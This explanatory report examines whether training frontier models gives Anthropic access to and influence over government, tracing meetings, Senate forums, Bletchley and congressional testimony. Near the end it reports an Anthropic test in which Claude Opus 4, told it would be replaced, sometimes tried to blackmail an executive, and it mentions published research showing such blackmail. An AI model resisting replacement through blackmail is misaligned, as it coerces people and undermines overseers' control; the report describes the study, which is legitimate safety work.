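# Does building leading AI models give Anthropic influence over policy and access to government?

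## What is the claim that building leading models buys policy influence?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 because they worried about the dangers of AI. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to prospectus figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Its shares went on sale in November 2026. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column hostile to the company, put its valuation at the sale at roughly $1.5 trillion. Public shareholders have little control. The seven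 co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Anthropic's leaders build advanced AI even though they believe it could cause a catastrophe. One of their several reasons is the belief that frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have more effect on policy than companies behind them. If Anthropic never gains this influence, or would have gained it without building the models, its other reasons have to justify the risk by themselves.

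### How Anthropic has put the claim

Discussions of this claim usually start with Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), which is mostly about research. Anthropic started from the premise that safety work has to be empirical, because researchers who rely on theory alone will worry about problems that never arise and miss ones that do. It then gave four reasons why the experiments need large models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how those methods behave as models grow. And if large future models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to develop "compelling evidence" of the danger, which Anthropic expected would require using such models. On this view, renting access to another company's model would not be enough, since some of the work requires researchers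 to train models and examine their internals.

Only the last of the four reasons bears directly on policy. To develop it, Anthropic sorted possible futures by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the worst future, where safety is close to impossible, its job would be to show that known techniques cannot prevent disaster and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could work to stop dangerous systems from being built. In the easiest future, it might turn to helping policymakers with the structural risks of AI. Anthropic also promised research on AI's social effects that would give policymakers "insights and tools".

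This role requires Anthropic to have firsthand experience of what it describes, but not to have many customers or the best product on the market. For example, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The 2023 argument therefore gives a reason to have a frontier model but much less reason to sell one, and it includes no prediction that officials would listen.

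The essay also announced a plan to make "externally legible commitments" to build models beyond a certain capability only if Anthropic could meet safety standards. These commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar rules, an effect it calls a "race to the top". The early RSP required Anthropic to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic replaced that requirement in February 2026 with public goals on which it would grade itself. According to the article, the company also suggested that the race to the top had not happened.

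By then Anthropic had stated a broader version of the policy rationale in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models and which it uses in training them. *Claude’s Constitution* describes Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. It also calls commercial success central to the mission, because that success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more impact on wider trends, including "policy issues and industry norms".

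Unlike the 2023 essay, that sentence presents sales as a way to influence policy, but it doesn't explain how. Revenue could pay for lobbyists or make Anthropic too important to the economy for officials to ignore. Sales to government could also lead civil servants who use Claude to take Anthropic more seriously. The wording fits all three, though they are very different kinds of influence.

Elsewhere, Anthropic stresses the knowledge it gains from building leading models. Its *Policy* web page claims a "front-row seat" to a technology whose consequences have not yet reached public debate. The page also says that industry alone should not govern AI and that only governments can set rules with the force of law. When Anthropic launched a research arm, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026, it said the Institute had information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Two months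 later, Anthropic (2026) set out the Institute's agenda and explicitly extended the argument of the 2023 essay. It said that close contact with frontier systems is necessary for studying AI's effects on security, the economy and society, as it is for safety research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the Institute part "early-warning system" and noted a promise to publish details of how AI tools were speeding up Anthropic's own work.

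Amodei restated the general case in October 2026 in a long reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced. He wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He meant mainly the effect on rival companies, but his list of achievements included both industry practice and public policy, such as work on state laws and a call for government power to block the release of models. One of Calvin's complaints was about a blunter version of the claim, an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". By thezvi's account, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that better.

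### From a leading model to a better policy

Together, these statements imply that Anthropic builds leading models, the models bring access to government, access brings credibility, credibility brings influence, and influence makes policy better. People who argue about Anthropic often conflate these steps, usually by treating access as influence, so the terms need fixed meanings.

| Part of the chain | Meaning | What would count as evidence |
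|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Anthropic trains models at or near the top of the field | Independent tests; the choices of customers who could buy from a rival |
| Access | A government invites, consults, briefs or contracts the company | Guest lists, meeting records, contracts; to tie access to the models, officials who name capability as the reason |
| Credibility | Officials treat what the company says as reliable evidence | Officials who cite Anthropic's findings in their own assessments, or act on them |
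| Influence | A government decision would have been different without the company | Drafts that change after Anthropic intervenes; officials' accounts of why they changed course |
| Better policy | The changed decision serves the public better than the one it replaced | Results, as judged by people with no stake in the company |

An invitation establishes only the second row. In September 2026, Tom Brown, a co-founder who had become Anthropic's main representative in Washington, discussed AI safety risks with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the Secretary of Commerce, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Few companies get access at that level, yet the Pentagon was still blacklisting Anthropic as a threat to its supply chain, and a Defense Department official said the department's stance on the company "has not changed". Officials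 may invite a company to question it, to warn it, or to show voters that they are doing something, and they can do all of this without believing the company.

An invitation also doesn't show that the models were the cause. One rough check is whether access rises and falls with the company's technical standing. *thezvi's Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's models compared less well with the competition in practical use. Brown's meeting and a White House lunch that Amodei attended both took place that quarter, so access apparently didn't depend on a narrow lead. The check is weak, though, because Anthropic remained near the frontier throughout, and that may be enough to get access.

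Credibility is harder to observe than access because it has to be inferred from how officials use what they hear. An official who repeats an Anthropic warning in a speech may simply find it convenient. Better evidence would be an agency that changes its own threat assessment after reading the company's data, or one that spends money to check a finding it would otherwise have ignored. Spending money on a check shows that officials thought the claim was worth testing, though it is easy to misread as distrust.

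Influence is the hardest part to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Three days before Brown's meeting, Amodei had published an essay calling for regulation and a slower pace at the frontier, and President Trump had dismissed fears about AI risk as "a hoax". By the end of the month, Trump had signed a voluntary accord with technology executives that endorsed outside auditors for AI systems. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, also reported a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents, warnings from former employees of AI companies, and a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails, all shortly before the November elections. Any of these could have changed Trump's position, as could Anthropic. Crediting Anthropic would require evidence beyond the timing,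 such as a provision that only Anthropic had proposed or testimony from someone who took part in the decision.

A match between what a company asked for and what a government did is therefore poor evidence of influence if the government was already heading there. A company can also lose most of an argument and still shift the result, and some influence leaves no trace, as when a legislator drops a clause before anybody outside the office has read it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes prospectus passages in which Anthropic warned investors that there was "no assurance that policymakers will adopt the approaches we support" and that its advocacy could provoke political backlash. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, so they don't show how much influence Anthropic expects to have, but they do confirm that it distinguishes taking part in policy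 from getting its way.

The last step has to be judged by a standard other than Anthropic's own preferences. If a government changes a rule at the company's request, and the change mostly helps the company, the influence is real but the policy is worse. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

The parts also need not happen in order. A researcher with a good reputation may be invited because they already have credibility. A government that badly needs a company's products may give in to its demands without believing the company's claims about risk.

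### What the models might supply

Anthropic's statements do not distinguish between three things that a frontier developer has and a government might care about, though each would produce a different pattern of influence.

One possible source of influence is private knowledge. A developer learns what a model can do before outsiders can try it, and also sees how customers use it afterwards. This head start can last months. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, the company could tell officials things they had few other ways of learning. For instance, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source software. If influence comes from private knowledge, Anthropic's should be greatest just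 after it discloses something new, and should fade as rivals publish similar findings or governments learn to produce their own.

Governments may also want the models themselves, to test or to use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do most of the government testing of Anthropic's models. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Anthropic submits its models to both for pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the public can use a model. The company also says it has provided Claude to all three branches of the US government and built a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website.

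Supplying a model to the government brings this kind of access. It gives officials a reason to keep talking to Anthropic, and perhaps to avoid a quarrel, but they can admire the model and still ignore the company's views on legislation. Anthropic and the government also depend on each other, so officials can use the relationship to press the company to change. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million Pentagon contract unless Anthropic rolled back its safeguards, as Duffy and Eadicicco reported.

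A company can also gain access to government because it is responsible for a risk. Governments summon an oil company after a spill whether or not they trust it, because it owns the well. Responsibility played a similar role in the September accord, in which, according to Eastland, the administration held to its view that AI companies are responsible for policing themselves. The heads of Nvidia and Meta signed alongside Amodei, so a reputation for caution was plainly not required. A company can gain this kind of access without any credibility, and the other participants may want its promises more than its advice.

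None of this rules out explanations that have little to do with frontier models. Anthropic has money, and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It also has well-connected staff. Wilcox names Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, both former Biden administration officials. And it has a reputation for taking safety seriously, which it built partly by publishing unflattering research on its own models, including experiments in which they proved capable of blackmail. Some of these advantages still depend on the models, since Anthropic's revenue comes from Claude. One way to separate the explanations is to compare Anthropic with organisations that have expert staff and a reputation for safety but no frontier model.

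## Why was Anthropic invited to the 2023 government meetings on AI?

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic was a two-year-old start-up with fewer than 200 employees. It had begun selling Claude to businesses in March and didn't open a Claude website to the public until July. Even so, its leaders met President Biden at the White House twice that year, briefed the UN Security Council, and took part in a closed Senate forum and the first global summit on AI safety. When the hosts gave a reason, they usually said that Anthropic was one of the companies leading the field. This explanation is convincing for the meetings restricted to companies but weaker for the larger ones, where many guests had never trained a large model.

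### The White House meeting of 4 May

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The White House (2023) described their companies as "at the forefront of AI innovation". Nine other senior officials attended, including the Secretary of Commerce and the national security adviser, and President Biden dropped by. The participant list included no academics or campaigners.

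The most direct evidence of how officials chose the guests concerns Meta. The company was investing heavily in AI, but officials did not invite its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an administration official told CNN the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". Meta did not fit that description. It had a well-known research lab, but its chief technology officer was still promising to commercialise generative AI by December.

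Anthropic barely qualified by that test, though, because it had almost no consumer product. Officials must have counted it as a leader for some other reason, most likely the quality of its model, because Claude was then one of the few chatbots comparable to ChatGPT.

However, official explanations of guest lists deserve some caution. Mollman recalled that Biden's White House left Tesla out of a 2021 event on electric vehicles, although Tesla clearly led that market. When reporters asked why, the press secretary pointed out that the carmakers standing with Biden were the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members.

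Officials used the May meeting to press the companies at least as much as to consult them. Biden said companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The discussion covered openness with policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate AI systems, and security against attackers. The official readout attributes no remarks to Amodei. The chief executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and promised to keep talking to the administration. Afterwards, all four companies declined to answer detailed questions about the outcome, according to Fox Business' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris*.

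Anthropic made one concrete promise that day, joining other companies in committing to a public evaluation of their AI systems at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that summer. CFO Dive also listed Hugging Face and Nvidia as participants in the evaluation, though neither was at the meeting.

### The UN Security Council session of 18 July

The Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, when the United Kingdom had the rotating presidency and could choose the speakers. Britain's ambassador named two outside briefers in her note to the Secretary-General about the plan, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023): Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. She gave no reason for choosing either. A UK government press release issued on the day of the debate, *Foreign Secretary to call for international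 cooperation*, called Anthropic a "leading AI company".

That label doesn't explain why Britain picked Anthropic over larger developers, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Part of the reason may be that governments already knew Clark. He had run policy at OpenAI, and the US Commerce Department had appointed him to its National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude.

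Clark used the invitation to argue that governments should rely less on companies like his. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he told members that they could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". He compared building AI systems to building engines without understanding combustion. He identified two main dangers, misuse and unpredictability, and said that having so few developers made the situation more fragile.

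Clark proposed testing as the remedy. Governments found it hard to write rules that held developers to account because there were no standards or best practices for checking frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Companies also had "an information advantage when dealing with Governments". Clark warned that governments risked regulatory capture unless they invested in their own ability to evaluate AI. Minutes earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had made a related point about a "huge skills gap" in governments.

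Clark also asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can create and sell. Anyone who does this, he said, "will become more influential over time". In the introduction to *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, his own text of the speech, Clark (2023) named the political power that AI gives private companies as one of the technology's two central issues. He argued that solving safety without solving this concentration of power could still leave society unstable. Anthropic's leaders usually present influence as a benefit of being at the frontier, but Clark treated it here as something governments should counterbalance.

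The session was a briefing, so Anthropic made no commitments and the Council made no decision that Clark could have changed. The session is good evidence of Anthropic's access and at most weak evidence of its credibility.

### The voluntary commitments of 21 July

Three days later, Amodei returned to the White House with representatives of Amazon, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) identified the people in the official photograph. Some of the larger companies sent presidents or heads of global affairs, while Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* again described all seven companies as leaders in AI.

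Inflection's presence suggests that officials invited Anthropic more because it trained very large models than because it was known for caution. Inflection was also a small start-up, founded in 2022, and had released its chatbot, Pi, in May. It had no comparable reputation for safety research, so officials looking mainly for cautious companies would have had little reason to include it. Both start-ups would belong on a list of every American company training very large models, as would Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model that same week.

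The companies made eight commitments, by the count in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). They promised to:

- test models internally and externally before release;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
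- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
- publish their models' capabilities and limitations;
- study AI's risks to society;
- build systems that help with society's largest problems.

The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The text named Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 among its examples of the systems a new model would have to surpass. By then, the administration was using Anthropic's model as one of its reference points for the most advanced AI available.

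Evaluation, security and transparency recur throughout the list. Anthropic favoured all three, but they were also the three areas officials had raised on 4 May, so none of this establishes that Anthropic shaped the terms.

The models did matter in a more practical way, because a company can only promise to test a model if it has one. The week before, Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss AI risks, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). Those groups could advise the administration on what companies should do, but they had no frontier models to make promises about.

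The commitments served as a template for longer than anyone checked whether companies were keeping them. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. In October, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, making part of one commitment a legal duty. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That March, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had removed its reference to the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them.

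The public can't easily judge whether the companies kept their commitments, because nobody was assigned to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half of the available marks, and the companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. A low score could reflect secrecy as well as inaction, particularly on security, where companies have reasons not to publish details.

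### The Senate forums

Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, but the Senate's largest effort on AI that year took place in private. Between September and December, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators mostly listened. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. Schumer's selection criterion was broader than the White House's. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*, he promised "top minds in artificial intelligence" together with people from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts. According to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum*, he also wanted sceptics from inside the industry with the technical experience to explain what changes might be needed.

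Anthropic's attendance is certain for only one of the nine Senate AI Insight Forums. VentureBeat's advance list of 22 participants for the first forum, on 13 September, included Clark, which shows that the organisers expected him but doesn't prove that he came. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the attendees of the other eight forums, and the only one from Anthropic is Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He attended the eighth forum, on 6 December, which was about risk, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and "doomsday scenarios".

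Anthropic had no one at the forums on innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy, copyright or national security. OpenAI's record was similar, with Altman at the first forum and its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, at the eighth. Microsoft and Google, which had far broader businesses, sent people to several of the sessions in between. Senators apparently saw Anthropic and OpenAI mainly as witnesses on extreme risk.

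Frontier developers were a small minority even at the forum. The 17 participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects. Schumer opened by giving each person at most 30 seconds to estimate the probability of doom. Russell later complained that the people who answered "zero" were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Miller quoted him and three other participants, but not Kaplan. Schumer's office published Kaplan's statement alongside those of the academics and campaigners in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody at the forum made a formal commitment on Anthropic's behalf.

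### Bletchley and the spread of "frontier AI"

By the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, "frontier AI" had become a category of government policy. Developers were already calling their most advanced models "frontier" models when *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from early July, used the term in a proposal for regulators. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. He had more than 20 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. None listed Anthropic as an affiliation.

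The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that ordinary product regulation would struggle with them because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers have trouble preventing misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities spread quickly to other people. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. The paper also warned that industry could capture such a system, and that licensing in particular could protect established companies from competition. That risk was plain because several of the companies that would need licences employed some of the paper's authors.

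The term spread within weeks. Woodward's note to the UN in mid-July referred to "AI frontier risks", and the UK government said in its press release that the coming summit would focus on risks "at the frontier of the technology". On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. In September, Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

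Anthropic had a natural place in policy discussions because officials focused on frontier models. If the chief concern is what the most capable models might do, the companies training them have the most relevant experience, however few customers they have. A small chatbot developer would have had a much weaker claim to attend meetings about biased hiring software or facial recognition. Anthropic helped to popularise the term "frontier", but so did its rivals, independent researchers and the British government, and there isn't enough evidence to say that any one of them was decisive.

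The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. More than 25 governments attended, including China's, along with some 40 businesses. A similar number of universities and civil-society groups also attended, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which study or campaign on AI's effects without building frontier models. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The declaration also covered some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm.

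Amodei spoke for Anthropic. He described the RSP, which the company had published six weeks earlier, and presented it as a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. Anthropic and other developers there backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. The voluntary agreement later gave British testers a basis for seeking access to Claude.

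### Were the models the reason?

The 2023 guest lists help show whether Anthropic was invited for its models or for another reason. Sales are the easiest reason to rule out, since the lists also included companies with thousands of times Anthropic's revenue. Funding is harder to rule out, because Google had reportedly invested about $300 million in Anthropic by early 2023. But investors had provided that money largely so that Anthropic could train large models.

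Officials wanted advice at some meetings and promises at others. For advice, they also invited many people who had no models. Zeng briefed the Security Council immediately after Clark, and Bengio and Russell sat in the same Senate forum as Kaplan. A safety-minded organisation with good researchers could have had this kind of access without joining the race to build AI. But the promises governments sought on 21 July and in the testing agreement at Bletchley had to come from developers, so expertise could not have substituted for having a model.

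This supports part of Anthropic's case for being at the frontier, because its models got it into negotiations that were closed to research institutes. But governments invited Anthropic because it was one of the companies whose behaviour they wanted to change, and they invited OpenAI, Meta and Inflection for the same reason. Anthropic may have argued for stronger commitments than the others would have offered, though the official records of these meetings don't establish whether it did.

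### The complaint that companies had too much access

Critics objected at the time that officials were letting the industry help write its own rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first Senate forum, called closed sessions for "tech giants" a "terrible precedent" for making laws. Miller estimated that about 60% of the guests at that forum were public figures from high-profile technology companies. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, said she was unhappy with the balance of the first, which was probably the most visible. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human-rights groups, signed an open letter to Sunak saying that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI would affect most.

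Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, which promotes open-source software, objected to the emphasis on frontier AI. He told Miller that people had used fear of future risks to make unwarranted and "possibly self-interested" attacks on open-source AI. Rules based on such fears could favour developers that keep their models closed, as Anthropic does.

The figures for the later forums weaken the complaint about numbers. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. At the eighth, participants discussed whether companies were exaggerating the danger in order to capture regulation. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea, but this is weak evidence against it, since several of them worked for the companies under suspicion.

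The objection to secrecy is stronger. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly in private, but "there's no accountability for what's said". Reporters could not watch, so outsiders have no full record of what Anthropic or anyone else asked senators to do and cannot reliably compare those requests with what the senators did next.

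## What did Anthropic tell Congress, and did lawmakers act on it?

Public hearings leave a fuller record than the closed Senate forums did, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's requests with what members of Congress did. In 2023 and 2025, its representatives asked mainly for safety testing of advanced models, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and more technical expertise in government. Members often repeated the company's findings, especially the alarming ones. But the requests that made progress were mostly ones members already supported, and Congress did not adopt the most demanding one, mandatory testing before release.

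### Amodei before the Senate, July 2023

On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described Anthropic as "known for being slow and careful to deploy the technology", so its reputation may have helped Amodei get the invitation.

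In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) explained why Anthropic builds a technology it considers so dangerous. He argued that the benefits could be enormous and that if the United States gave the technology up, its adversaries would not. His third reason, which Anthropic had also given in an essay that March, was that safety work needs powerful models. He wrote that being at the frontier put Anthropic in a strong position to "see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today".

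He urged senators to write policy for the models that would exist in two or three years. By his rough measure, a model's power was the product of three things: the number of chips used to train it, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of those chips, which doubled every one to two years; and the efficiency of the training algorithms, which doubled every year. Together, these rates imply roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year. But this only estimates what goes into a model, so legislators can't use it to predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

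Amodei made three requests:

- Secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models, with strict cybersecurity standards for companies like Anthropic.
- Require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release.
- Fund research on testing, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed National AI Research Resource for scientists outside the big companies.

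He accepted that the second might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and said this might be necessary.

Only some of this drew on experience that only a developer would have. Many people who don't develop models could have argued for chip controls, and when Hawley asked about restricting components made in China, Amodei said he didn't know much about that issue. He spoke from direct experience when he described running a model. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, alter the model and cut off a user, but it can do none of this once it releases the model for anyone to download. His most important firsthand evidence concerned biological weapons.

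### The biological-weapons forecast

Over the previous six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could help people misuse biology, focusing on steps that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. They found that existing systems could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably".

Amodei then extrapolated that in two to three years there was a substantial risk that AI could fill in all the missing pieces, allowing many more people to attempt a large-scale attack, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. At the end of the hearing, he gave the senators target dates of 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

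Senators couldn't check the finding from what Amodei gave them. He described it only in outline and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. His written testimony contains no scores and no comparison with what people could do with a search engine. Withholding the details was reasonable, since they might have helped an attacker, but it meant the public had to trust Anthropic. Amodei also said that the government officials his company had briefed all found the results "disquieting", but their reaction doesn't show whether anyone had checked the work.

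Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had already raised similar worries with the Senate that March. Anthropic added that it had looked for early signs of the danger in real models and found them.

Early evidence from outside Anthropic was less worrying. In January 2024, RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. But the experiment tested 2023 models, so it is better evidence about Amodei's starting point than about his forecast.

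By 2025, newer models were doing much better on Anthropic's own tests of designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, prepared for a House hearing that June, Clark (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February, scored about 50 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored over 80. Also in May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

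These results support the direction of the forecast and, roughly, its timing, but they do not establish that AI could supply every missing piece. A model can answer questions about a pathogen correctly without enabling a novice to produce one, because production also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Anthropic's reason for the safeguards, that it could not rule out the danger, was also a weaker claim than the forecast, since a danger that cannot be ruled out may still not exist.

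The absence of an attack would not refute Amodei either, because his forecast was about what would happen without safeguards. A capable model with few safeguards would be a better test. Clark described one candidate, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its updated version refused only 4 of 24 questions about biological weaponisation that experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. But it scored only about 22 on the pathogen evaluations. By Anthropic's figures, the model that refused the fewest questions was generally much less capable, although R1 beat the latest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation. By the middle of 2025, no model clearly had both the high capability and the weak safeguards that Amodei feared.

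### Did senators treat the developer differently?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the 2023 hearing, shows that senators asked all three witnesses about threats to elections, defences against rogue AI, and what Congress should do first. Amodei was the only one who answered on behalf of a company.

Hawley first asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amodei could not give an exact figure, but agreed that press reports of at least 10% sounded about right. Hawley asked why the companies had not announced the deal at the time and whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Later, he raised reports of poorly paid Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing material for OpenAI, and asked how common this was in the industry. Amodei replied that Anthropic used AI for some of that work. He said its contractors' workers were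 mostly in the United States and Canada, and all earned more than California's minimum wage.

Senators asked the professors for judgements that would have been less convincing coming from a company. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. When Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked why researchers needed access to social media companies' data, Bengio said that many academics have no commercial ties and have reputations to protect.

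Blumenthal, by contrast, used Amodei as a technical adviser. He mentioned a private conversation in which Amodei had described Anthropic's biological testing, and contrasted its use of leading experts with another company's apparent reliance on graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but wanted rules that could change as people learned which tests worked. This exchange is better evidence of Anthropic's credibility than the invitation was, because Blumenthal was treating the company's practice as a possible model for legislation.

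Even so, the professors gave warnings as grave as Amodei's, though neither had a frontier model, and in some respects they asked for more. Russell insisted on a national agency and wanted there to be a power to force unsafe systems off the market. Bengio called for licences. Amodei supported a recall mechanism when Blumenthal raised the idea, but he had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones wider powers.

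### Clark before the House China committee, June 2025

Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, alongside Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) records him mainly arguing that America could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to make the technology safe. He said powerful AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

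Clark asked for stronger export controls, more money for CAISI to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. He also estimated that the country needed 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. In his written testimony, he asked procurement officials to approve whole families of models rather than each new version, and to buy directly from AI companies. Both changes might have helped agencies get better tools sooner, but they would also have made it easier for Anthropic to sell to the government.

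Two of his claims were based on Anthropic's own experiments. In the first experiment, researchers made Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. In the second, Anthropic tested DeepSeek's models with some of the security tests it used for its own models, and concluded that DeepSeek's were about six months behind the leading American models when released.

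Anthropic had private tests and staff who knew how to interpret them. But DeepSeek's models were free to download, and Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved like Claude in the blackmail test. A well-funded lab without its own frontier model could have done much of this work.

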